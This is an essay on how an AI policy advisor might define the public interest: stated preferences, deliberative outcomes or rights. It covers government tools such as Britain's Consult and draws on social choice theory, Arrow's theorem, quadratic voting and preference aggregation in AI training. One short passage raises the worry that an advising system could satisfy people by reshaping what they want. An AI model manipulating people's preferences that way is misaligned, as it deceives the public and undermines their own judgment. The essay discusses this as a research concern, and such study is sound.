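# What an AI Policy Advisor Should Treat as the Public Interest: Stated Preferences, Deliberative Outcomes or Rights

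## What an AI policy advisor does and three ways to define its target

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that helps officials analyse, compare or draft public policy while a human keeps the legal power to decide. As of late 2026, such systems sort replies to public consultations in Britain, summarise bills for the legislature of North Dakota and draft transport regulations in Washington. Although much of this work looks clerical, a system that ranks policies or affects which objections reach a minister's summary must have a target, meaning something it treats as the public interest, even if nobody has specified one. Three possible targets have serious defenders: what people say they want, what a representative group of them concludes after informed discussion, and what people's rights permit regardless of what the majority thinks.

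### What governments use these systems for

The best documented system is Consult. The Incubator for AI, a team inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it to read replies to consultations, which are open calls for comment on a policy. There are around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

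DSIT published the steps in May 2025. A language model labels each written answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It reads the answers in batches, lists the topics, merges duplicates and rewords one-sided topics. For a consultation on junk food advertising, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The model then rereads every answer and marks the topics each one raises. DSIT wrote that the tool "makes no decisions", and civil servants can change any of its output.

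In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used Consult on Pathways to Work, a plan to change disability benefits. DWP's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) counts 47,983 responses. Fewer than a third answered the department's 17 questions, and most of the rest came from a campaigning website that had run its own surveys. For each of the department's questions, Consult proposed a long list of themes, officials edited it down, and Consult tagged the answers using the shorter list. Ministers still made the decision about the policy.

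Consult appeals to departments because it is fast and cheap. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Departments now join a waiting list to use it, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) page gives 2027 as the date for full rollout. The Department for Transport, which says it runs around 55 consultations a year, has a similar tool that tags a response with a theme only when most of several language models agree. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* notes that this tool was less accurate for some demographic groups.

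ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work, leaving the rest to them. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule.

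It also uses AI at the other end of the process, to analyze public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, describes software that sorts comments and detects their sentiment, and a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. Officials remain responsible for the rule, and federal law requires them to reach it through reasoning.

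### Where a view of the public interest gets in

Ordinary choices about what to ask, what to list and what to count gave Consult an implicit definition of the public interest, although nobody at DWP typed one in.

DWP had proposed a stricter test for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for disabled people. It consulted on what support it could offer those who would lose the money. Whether to make the test stricter was outside the consultation, but by DWP's count, 52% of replies called for keeping the existing criteria. DWP chose to report this, even though the government had by then dropped the policy. Another team could have left this theme out in good faith. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) explains that, in a 2026 consultation on children's lives online, officials discarded themes they found repetitive or not relevant.

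Ranking themes by count already assumes a view of what matters. "Ethical and Legal Implications" came seventh among the themes in answers to the same benefits question, at 9.1%. An advisor that weighs objections by how many people raise them would treat this theme as minor, but if its target is rights, one sound legal objection could be enough to reject the policy, even if only one respondent raised it. Consult's makers lean towards counting. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes theme rankings as "the key driver of policy recommendations", and when the team tested whether tagging differences would change the rankings on the benefits consultation, it left out every theme raised by fewer than 5% of responses. By contrast, DSIT's caveat on the 2026 exercise says that consultations "are not representative polls" and that their purpose is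 to collect the range of views.

Someone also has to decide when two themes are the same. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through several methods of analysis. A statistical model produced 14 rough topics, and analysts working with a customised chatbot arrived at 12 themes. A scripted pipeline that read each document separately produced 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes cut to nine using criteria the researchers wrote. Turobov and Coyle conclude that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". This applies to a benefits consultation at least as well as to UN papers.

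A model that helps draft an American regulation can influence policy through the preamble, where the agency explains what harm the rule addresses, what it expects the rule to cost and why it rejected objections. One staff member recalled the Transportation Department's presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad", but a model that writes this passage picks which harms to mention. Missing policy options are harder to spot than missing harms. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, worry that a congressional office may overlook certain policies depending on whether it relies on Claude, Grok or ChatGPT. This is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence.

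Human advisors also rely on untested assumptions about the public. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls that in April 2022 Britain's Ministry of Justice ordered prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", saying that soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert has found no poll on the question. A bad guess like this affects one directive, but a bad merging rule in Consult would affect every consultation it processes.

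### Three targets and one policy

On 15 June 2026 the British government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, due to begin in early 2027 (Atherton, Hanckel and colleagues, *Young People and Social Media Bans*). If an AI policy advisor had compared the ban with a narrower law against particular features, such as feeds designed to be addictive, its recommendation would have depended on its target.

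A stated preference is what a person says they want in a poll, vote or consultation, without special preparation. This target clearly favors the ban. DSIT (2026) reported that 9 in 10 parents backed it, and that two-thirds of young people thought under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. The advisor still has to choose whose answers to count. In the full questionnaire, 72% of parents said the risks of social media for children strongly outweigh the benefits, compared with 52% of all respondents.

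A deliberative outcome is what a representative group concludes after receiving balanced information and discussing it. The usual way to reach one is to convene a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population. In a hypothetical case, 100 people spend four weekends with doctors, teenagers, police officers and platform engineers. Most of them arrive in favour of the ban but leave preferring the narrower law, because they have come to doubt that age checks work. A real group might move in the opposite direction, or not at all.

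A rights constraint limits what government may do to a person, even with majority support. CRIN's *UK: A social media ban protects platforms, not children* cites an assessment by Scotland's children's commissioner, who found that current evidence does not show a blanket ban to be a proportionate, effective or enforceable way to protect children's rights. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Submission to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) considers the government's proposals under the rights to free expression, private life and protection from discrimination. An advisor that accepted the Scottish finding would rule out the ban until the government produced better evidence, regardless of what the 9 in 10 parents want. Preferences and deliberative outcomes can rank policies, but rights mostly determine which policies are permissible, so they give little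 help in choosing between two permissible laws.

### Delegates and trustees

Elected representatives faced a version of this choice long before computers. On 3 November 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected to Parliament for Bristol, told the city's voters that he would not take instructions from them. Bristol's other new member had said that his will ought to give way to theirs. Burke answered that a representative owes constituents his judgment as well as his labour, and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who does what constituents say a delegate, and one who does what he judges best for them a trustee.

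Burke's argument rested on the view that government is a matter of reason. He granted that if it were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he saw no sense in people deciding before the discussion, three hundred miles away from those who heard the arguments.

An AI policy advisor can be a delegate, which copies the public's opinions, or a trustee, which judges the public's interests. Given a draft law and a polling archive, a delegate predicts what the public would say. A trustee might advise against a popular tax cut because it expects the people who like the cut to end up worse off. Frazier and Reddie, who want to score government models on how closely they reason like a panel of citizens, concede that a model that tracks the public is also rewarded for matching the public's mistakes. The trustee's weakness is that it needs some account of what is good for people, which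 at present comes largely from its developer.

A deliberative target falls between the delegate and trustee roles. The advisor follows the views of others, as a delegate would, but it follows people who have first heard the arguments, which Burke said distant voters could not do. Rights constrain the advisor in either role.

The comparison with Burke fails because voters cannot remove a language model. Burke lost support in Bristol and withdrew from the 1780 election there. With a language model, voters can punish only the politicians whose departments rely on it.

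### Four schools behind the dispute

Public choice studies politics on the assumption that voters, officials and lobbies respond to incentives as people do in markets. Its classic statement is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. People in this tradition distrust anyone who claims to know the public's interest better than the public does, so they have reason to doubt trustees. They also have reason to doubt polls, because a single vote almost never changes a result and voters therefore have little incentive to study policy.

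Social choice is the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings or judgments into a collective one. Its best-known results concern problems with doing this. For example, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so what the group wants depends on the counting rule.

Deliberative democrats such as Jürgen Habermas and James Fishkin argue that a majority's opinion gets its authority from the reasons people exchanged in forming it, so an opinion nobody has had to defend has much less authority.

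Rights-based constitutionalism prevents majorities from deciding some matters. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over collective goals. Courts in many countries apply a softer version, the proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and do enough good to justify its harms. The Scottish commissioner's word "proportionate" belongs to this tradition.

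### What it is, who decides, how to know

Disputes about AI advisors often fail to separate what the public interest is, who may decide it, and how an advisor could know it. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone may believe that the public interest in the social media case is children's long-run welfare, but that only Parliament may decide on a ban. Someone else may believe that stated preferences define the public interest, but that a consultation is a poor way to learn them. DSIT warned that poorer families were underrepresented among respondents to its consultation, and it commissioned a representative survey to run alongside it.

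Official assurances about Consult tend to answer one of these questions but sound as if they answer them all. The assurance that officials approve the themes and ministers make the policy is about who decides. The Incubator for AI's evaluation is about knowing. Reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers who checked the same responses matched each other exactly on 65%. This comparison is biased in Consult's favour because both reviewers started from its tags, and two people who correct the same draft will usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft.

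A perfect score would show only that Consult tags answers as a careful official would, against a list that officials had approved. It would not show that a theme's importance should be measured by how many people raise it. An evaluation like this one can detect measurement error, where an advisor measures its chosen target inaccurately, but not target error, where it accurately measures the wrong target. The 73% score doesn't depend on whether the target is the right one.

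## The case for following what people say they want

An advisor that follows stated preferences recommends the policy people say they prefer, even if its own analysis suggests that another would be better for them. Defenders of this approach argue that any alternative gives somebody the power to overrule the public, and that nobody has a good enough claim to that power. They can hold this view without believing that the public is wise.

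### Equality, paternalism and accountability

In a poll or a vote, a cleaner and a cabinet secretary count the same. If an advisor weights people's answers by how well informed they are, or replaces the answers with an estimate of what people would want on reflection, some citizens count for more than others, probably those who already have more education and money.

People also know things about their own lives that government officials don't. A claimant who stands to lose a disability benefit knows which bill she would stop paying. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about how settlers on a new planet might design a democracy, uses this point against restricting the vote to well-informed people. It argues that the restriction would discard information about what the population values and give leaders little reason to heed those who had lost their votes. Anti-paternalists add the moral objection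 that overriding an adult's choice for her own good treats her as a child, even if the official is right about what is good for her.

The anti-paternalist argument applies to fewer preferences than it seems to, because many policy preferences are about other people's lives. The 9 in 10 British parents who backed a social media ban for under-16s were saying what teenagers should be allowed to do. There may be good reasons to follow them, but anti-paternalism isn't one. It is a much stronger reason to accept the claimant's answer about her own benefit than to accept her neighbour's answer about it.

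Stated preferences are also easier to check. If an advisor reports that 62% of people favour a policy, anyone can run another poll. Critics have no comparable way to test a claim that the policy serves people's real interests, and a minister can always reply that voters will be grateful later.

In his 1986 Nobel lecture, the public choice economist James Buchanan urged economists to stop giving advice as if a benevolent despot employed them, an argument he credited to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Politicians want to win elections, and officials have budgets and careers to protect. A better standard of the public interest is therefore useful only if the people who apply it have some reason to apply it honestly.

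Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues extend this suspicion to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), although they reject preferences as the target for alignment. They expect "a tyranny of creator values" rather than an impartial AI planner, because every company that could build such a planner needs to raise capital and has to obey a national government.

Buchanan's warning doesn't by itself justify relying on opinion polls. He favoured constitutional rules that require wide agreement, because a majority can also use the state to take from everyone else. The people who write poll questions have interests too.

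### Whether governments already ignore ordinary people

An advisor that followed stated preferences would be most valuable if governments currently neglected them. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, it estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

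The preferences of median-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for median-income citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, but often get what they want anyway because the affluent tend to want the same things.

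Critics have focused on this overlap. Bashir (2015) argued that because the two groups' preferences are highly correlated, the data don't justify strong conclusions about which group causes policy. Gilens, answering another critic in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, stressed that influence differs from congruence, since a group may like a policy without having affected it.

That critic has since found a more serious problem. To find out whom the government follows, Gilens had looked in earlier work only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that this step can create the result. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Support among the poor tended to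 be lower for those proposals than for the ones the poor liked more, which passed less often. Pooling the two sets therefore hides the link between what the poor want and what happens, even though the link exists within each set, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

Enns simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, then applied Gilens's method to it. The method estimated the influence of the poor at −0.01 and that of the affluent at 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had found for the real United States.

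The 2014 study instead kept all the proposals and corrected for survey error. Enns found that its results depend on how much of that error the income groups are assumed to share. But he doesn't claim that the groups have equal influence. When he simulated a country that followed only the affluent, his own corrected method wrongly showed that the poor had influence too. The groups' preferences are too similar for these data to separate their influence. He could still estimate the influence of the public as a whole, which was about as large as that of business groups.

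The claim that American policy ignores ordinary people is therefore unproven, and the case for an advisor that follows people's preferences shouldn't rest on it. Even if the claim were true, better information might not help. Pollsters had already asked about every proposal in the data, so politicians who went against the public could easily have known it. An advisor could at least put on record where policy departs from public opinion, which would make it harder for politicians to defy the public quietly.

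An advisor that treats submissions from organised groups as a sample of public opinion could be misled. In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of business groups had a slightly negative correlation with the preferences of average citizens (−0.10), and those of membership groups had only a weak positive one (0.12).

### From answers to a collective choice

Following stated preferences still requires deciding how to ask for them and how to combine the answers. A yes-or-no poll is easy to answer, but it doesn't show what people would give up to get what they want. Someone can favour both lower taxes and better-funded schools, and two separate polls will record both wishes without showing the conflict between them.

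Rankings contain more information, but they need a counting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Under the Borda count, an option gets two points from each voter who ranks it first and one from each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first because only six voters rank it first, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, a third well-known rule. The rules can each pick a different winner because a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

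Numerical ratings let people show how strongly they feel, but also let them exaggerate. Suppose two people rate a policy 6 out of 10 and a third would honestly rate it 3. The average is 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4 by answering 0. The median is 6 either way. It resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far the other ratings are from the middle, but for the same reason it loses most of the information about how strongly people feel.

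Economists often measure how strongly people want a policy by their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to get it or avoid it. This makes people consider a cost, and it puts a quieter road and a shorter bus journey on the same scale. But it also gives more weight to people with more money. A pensioner who would pay £20 a year to keep a bus route may need it far more than a commuter needs a faster road he would pay £200 for.

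### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

Suppose 100 people vote on a policy that would give 60 of them one unit of benefit each and take three units from each of the other 40. It passes by 60 to 40, even though the gains add up to 60 units and the losses to 120, a net loss of 60. A majority vote doesn't reflect this because everyone has one vote, however much they stand to gain or lose.

The sum matters only if adding up benefits is the right way to judge a policy. The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for this in 1955, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that person i ranks gambles by the average value of some utility function Uᵢ. Suppose that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that everyone shares the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Finally, suppose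 that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, society does too. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are the same for every policy x. Roughly, the proof works because unanimity makes social utility depend only on individual utilities. Under expected utility theory, the value of a 50–50 gamble is halfway between the values of its two outcomes, both for each person and for society. A function that preserves these halfway points has to be linear, which makes it a weighted sum.

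The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone choosing a society without knowing which member they would be should give each position the same probability. The theorem also doesn't provide a common unit. Doubling every number in a person's utility function leaves that person's preferences unchanged, so the losers' 3 could equally be a 6. An advisor needs some other way to compare one person's utility with another's, and an ordinary poll doesn't provide it.

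Some people also reject the idea that only the sum of utilities matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but someone who multiplies utilities instead of adding them will choose the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

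Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, is a way to measure how strongly people feel about an issue without simply taking their word for it. Each voter has a budget of credits and can cast several votes on one issue, but casting n votes takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Because the third vote takes five more credits, people cast it only if the issue matters a lot to them compared with other uses of the credits.

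In the simplest model, a voter gains u if her side wins, and each vote she casts raises the chance of that by a small amount p. Casting v votes is then worth puv − v² to her, which is highest when v = pu/2, so she casts votes in proportion to her stake.

In the example, if each of the 60 winners casts one vote, each of the 40 losers casts three. The policy now loses 120 to 60, which agrees with the sum of utilities. But this happens only if voters can also use their credits on other issues. If everyone gets nine credits for this issue alone, all 100 people will cast three votes each, and the policy will pass 180 to 120. Quadratic voting therefore suits a list of competing priorities better than a single question. When Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried it in 2019, each member had 100 tokens to spread across about a hundred bills.

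Even then, the method measures only how much an issue matters to someone compared with the other issues on the list, so a person with one grievance will seem to feel more strongly about it than a person with five equally serious grievances feels about each of theirs. Organised groups also have an advantage. One person needs 81 credits to cast nine votes, but nine people who agree to cast one vote each need only nine credits in total. Campaigns can exploit this by trading votes among their supporters, and individuals can do so by using several accounts.

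### Preferences in AI training

The language models behind an AI policy advisor already reflect a kind of collective preference. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this process has to resolve the disagreement somehow.

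Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the method openly, with help from social choice theory. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers, and developers combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training. In another, a model learns to predict a person's ratings from their characteristics, and developers combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population.

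Halpern and colleagues show how the standard training method combines people's preferences when nobody chooses a rule for doing so. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, so it favours answers that few people mind over answers that some love and others hate. With a simple enough reward model, it can rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second. It also loses information about how strongly people feel. If each person makes one comparison, an indifferent population produces the same data as one that is bitterly and evenly split. This problem looks fixable, since under fairly mild assumptions two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart.

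Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think counting preferences better won't be enough. A preference is just an ordering of two options, without the reasons behind it. If most residents oppose a new road, an advisor that knows only this can't tell whether they would accept a tunnel, which might satisfy those who dislike the noise but not those who dislike the cost. Some people may have no ranking to report because they care about things they can't put on one scale. The answers also depend on what people are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't mean they think it should write them.

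Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For a policy advisor, these standards might resemble a civil service code.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tried to capture what choices leave out by also using people's written reasons. In one example, an annotator compared two polite replies to a nonsense question and chose the longer one. A model might infer from this choice that people like detail, but the annotator had actually found the other reply dismissive. Bell and colleagues turned reasons like this, together with general statements about how AI should behave, into a list of principles. Their final test still relied on stated preferences, since they asked people to choose between this list and one inferred from choices alone. Most people preferred the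 list that drew on reasons and general statements.

I think the objection applies mainly to thin questions.

 A consultation with free-text answers already collects reasons, and an advisor can report them while leaving the verdict to the public.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the problem that people form their preferences partly through interaction with the systems that ask about them, so a system could satisfy people by changing what they want. More text won't solve this problem. *Democracy on Mars 3* imagines AI advisors that talk voters through contradictions in their views, and concedes that it is hard to say where this ends and persuasion begins. One precaution is to take preferences from surveys that the advisor doesn't run.

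### Hostile preferences

Some people support a policy because it hurts someone. Suppose a council proposes to close a site where ten Travellers live. Each of them would lose five units of welfare, and 60 neighbours would gain one unit each. The closure would win a vote by 60 to 10, and its total gains of 60 units would exceed its total losses of 50. But 20 of the neighbours would gain only the satisfaction of seeing the Travellers forced out. If the advisor leaves out those 20 units, the gains fall to 40, which is less than the Travellers would lose.

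In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from social utility. He argued that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help that person hurt another. He still counted the person's other preferences.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a similar filter in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He distinguished filters, which limit what goes into a collective decision, from rights, which block some of the results. He also thought people do some of the filtering themselves, because anyone who argues in public has to give reasons that others might accept.

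But people can hide their motives. The 20 hostile neighbours can write that they are worried about traffic, and their answers will look just like those of neighbours who really are. To filter them out, an advisor has to guess at motives, so a model or an official decides which of the public's wishes count. Conitzer and colleagues similarly ask whether someone could abuse corrections for psychological biases to remove inconvenient feedback. Removing malice wouldn't be enough, since Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows that even well-meant preferences about other people's private lives can conflict with individual freedom.

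Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving people more weight, or in some cases a veto, when a decision could harm them. An advisor that did this would not have to guess at motives, and it would protect the Travellers whatever their neighbours' reasons were. However, it would no longer count everyone equally, and giving the Travellers a veto would in effect add a rights constraint.

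## Whether there is a public preference to find

An advisor can follow the public's wishes only if those wishes stay much the same no matter who asks the questions and counts the answers. Social choice theorists have shown that a group may have no collective ranking even when each member ranks the options consistently. Many public choice economists doubt that voters know enough for their answers to be worth following. Lobbyists have also found ways to fake the answers.

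### Majorities that go in circles

The earlier choice about under-16s and social media could have three options: a full ban, a narrower law against addictive features, and no new law. Suppose the voters fall into three blocs.

- 35% want the ban most, then the narrower law, then no new law.
- 33% want the narrower law most, then no new law, then the ban.
- 32% want no new law most, then the ban, then the narrower law. They would rather leave platforms alone, but they think a half-measure would bring all the bureaucracy and none of the benefit.

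The ban beats the narrower law by 67 to 33, and the narrower law beats having no new law by 68 to 32. But having no new law beats the ban by 65 to 35. Whatever the advisor recommends, there is another option that about two-thirds of the public prefers. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

The obvious response is to look for a better counting rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what any such rule should do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

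- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

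Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a single list meets all five conditions. An advisor that combines rankings this way will therefore break at least one of them, and its developers ought to know which.

Pairwise majority voting breaks the second, as the example shows. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, always produces a ranking but breaks the last. For every 100 voters here, the ban gets 102 points, the narrower law 101 and no new law 97. Suppose six of the 33 voters in the second bloc come to prefer no new law to the narrower one. They still rank the ban last, so nobody has changed their mind between the ban and no new law, but no new law now beats the ban by 103 points to 102.

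According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. His conclusion seems too strong, because Arrow's independence condition is open to doubt. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition treats relevant options as irrelevant. In the American election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was also on the ballot. An advisor could reasonably drop this condition, but its ranking of two policies would then sometimes depend on which other policies were listed, which gives power to whoever writes the list.

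### Tactical answers and chosen agendas

The six voters in the Borda example could have had another motive. Perhaps they still liked the narrower law best, but saw that the ban was about to win and ranked "no new law" first to stop it. They would have gotten their second choice instead of their last, and the advisor would have received the same ballots.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from ranked ballots, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the winner or some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. So an advisor that publishes its counting rule, as it probably should, also shows campaigners how to manipulate it. The risk is small in an ordinary poll, where respondents don't know what others will say and one answer in a thousand rarely matters. It is larger in an open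 consultation, where a campaign can tell thousands of supporters what to answer.

Richard McKelvey's 1976 result concerns the person who sets the agenda. A budget split among three districts illustrates it. Each district cares only about its own share, measured in millions of pounds, and each new proposal goes to a vote against the last winner.

| Proposal | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Districts in favour of the change |
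|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| First change | 49 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second change | 60 | 0 | 39 | 1 and 3 |
| Third change | 0 | 20 | 79 | 2 and 3 |
| Fourth change | 1 | 21 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

A majority approves every step, but all three districts end up worse off than they started. McKelvey studied policies that differ in two or more respects, such as the level of a tax and the strictness of a regulation, and voters who prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal. He showed that a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless there is a policy that no other policy can beat by majority vote, which is unusual. He assumed that voters judge each proposal honestly without looking ahead, but real legislators do look ahead, and constitutional rules can block some of the steps.

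A drafting tool could follow such a chain by accident if it repeatedly rewrote a bill and kept each new version that most people preferred to the previous one. Its log would show majority support for every change it kept. A simple safeguard is to compare the final version with the original as well. In the table, the starting budget beats the final one by three districts to none.

### How often cycles happen

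Cycles arise only from a particular kind of disagreement. The three social media options form a scale from no new law, through the narrower law, to the ban. The first two blocs each have a favourite option and like the others less the further they are from it on the scale, which social choice theorists call single-peaked preferences. The third bloc's preferences are not single-peaked, because it likes both ends of the scale better than the middle.

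Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same scale, and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting always gives a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. If the third bloc ranked the narrower law second, that law would beat the ban by 65 to 35 and no new law by 68 to 32. Partial agreement can also be enough, since the narrower law would still beat the ban by 51 to 49 if only 18 of the 32 changed. Some evidence suggests that deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked.

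Mackie also reexamined the historical cases that Riker and others had presented as cycles. He argued that nearly all of them depended on mistakes about what the legislators had wanted, and that well-documented cycles are rare. If each voter were equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three options, a large electorate would have a cycle only about 9% of the time, though the figure rises with more options. But most polls don't collect full rankings, so some cycles must go unseen.

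The possibility of cycles is therefore a good reason for an advisor to ask for rankings, but not to give up on stated preferences. Agenda power is the more serious worry because it can affect the result even without a cycle. DWP exercised it just by choosing what to ask in its disability benefits consultation.

### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Separate polls on taxes and spending can hide a conflict in one person's wishes. They can also produce a conflict that no individual voter has. Suppose the government's budget is balanced, growth won't pay for any changes, and the electorate is divided into equal thirds.

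| | Lower taxes | Higher spending | Balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter has a coherent plan, but the majority's three answers can't all hold at once. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that every rule for combining judgments that meets a few conditions similar to Arrow's, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce the same inconsistency.

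An advisor that summarised these polls would report each majority correctly, but the finance minister couldn't satisfy all three. If the advisor asked about only two of the issues and let the third follow, its choice of questions would determine the budget. Following the majorities on taxes and spending would produce a deficit. Following those on spending and the balance would rule out tax cuts, and following those on taxes and the balance would rule out spending increases.

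Asking people to choose between complete budgets avoids the contradiction. In this example each budget would get a third of the vote, so the advisor would have to ask for second choices, and the resulting majority preferences could form a cycle. Asking about complete budgets is still better, because people have to consider what their preferences cost. But the question is also much harder to answer, which matters if people know little about public finance.

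### Whether voters know enough

Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why people might reasonably know little about politics. Suppose the better of two governments would be worth £5,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Working out which government is better is then worth half a penny to her. If she decides not to bother, economists call this rational ignorance. The incentive to learn is weaker still in an opinion poll, because her answer doesn't count towards electing a government.

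A majority can be right even when most voters don't know the answer. If 100 of 1,000 voters know the right answer and the other 900 toss coins, the coin tosses split roughly evenly and the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the 900 share a misconception and are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less than 1% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem makes the general point. It is one of the two best-known arguments for majority rule, according to List, in *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*. (The other, May's theorem, is about fair procedure and has nothing to do with getting the right answer.) Let 101 people vote independently between two options, and let each have a probability p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

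P = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is 55%, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If p is 45%, it is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, these figures become more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%, respectively. A bigger sample therefore makes the majority less likely to be right when the typical person is more likely to be wrong than right.

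The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If the 101 people get their opinions from five newspapers with about equal readerships, and each newspaper is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 59% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether age checks can keep 14-year-olds off a platform. It probably doesn't apply to the question of how much freedom a 14-year-old should have.

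Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that on economic policy p, the probability that a voter is right, is often below one half. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions. The public was more hostile to markets and to foreigners, more inclined to value jobs for their own sake, and more pessimistic about the economy. Much of the gap remained after he adjusted for income, job security, party and ideology. Going a step beyond Downs, he argued that a false belief about tariffs has almost no consequences for the voter who holds it, so she may keep it because she likes it.

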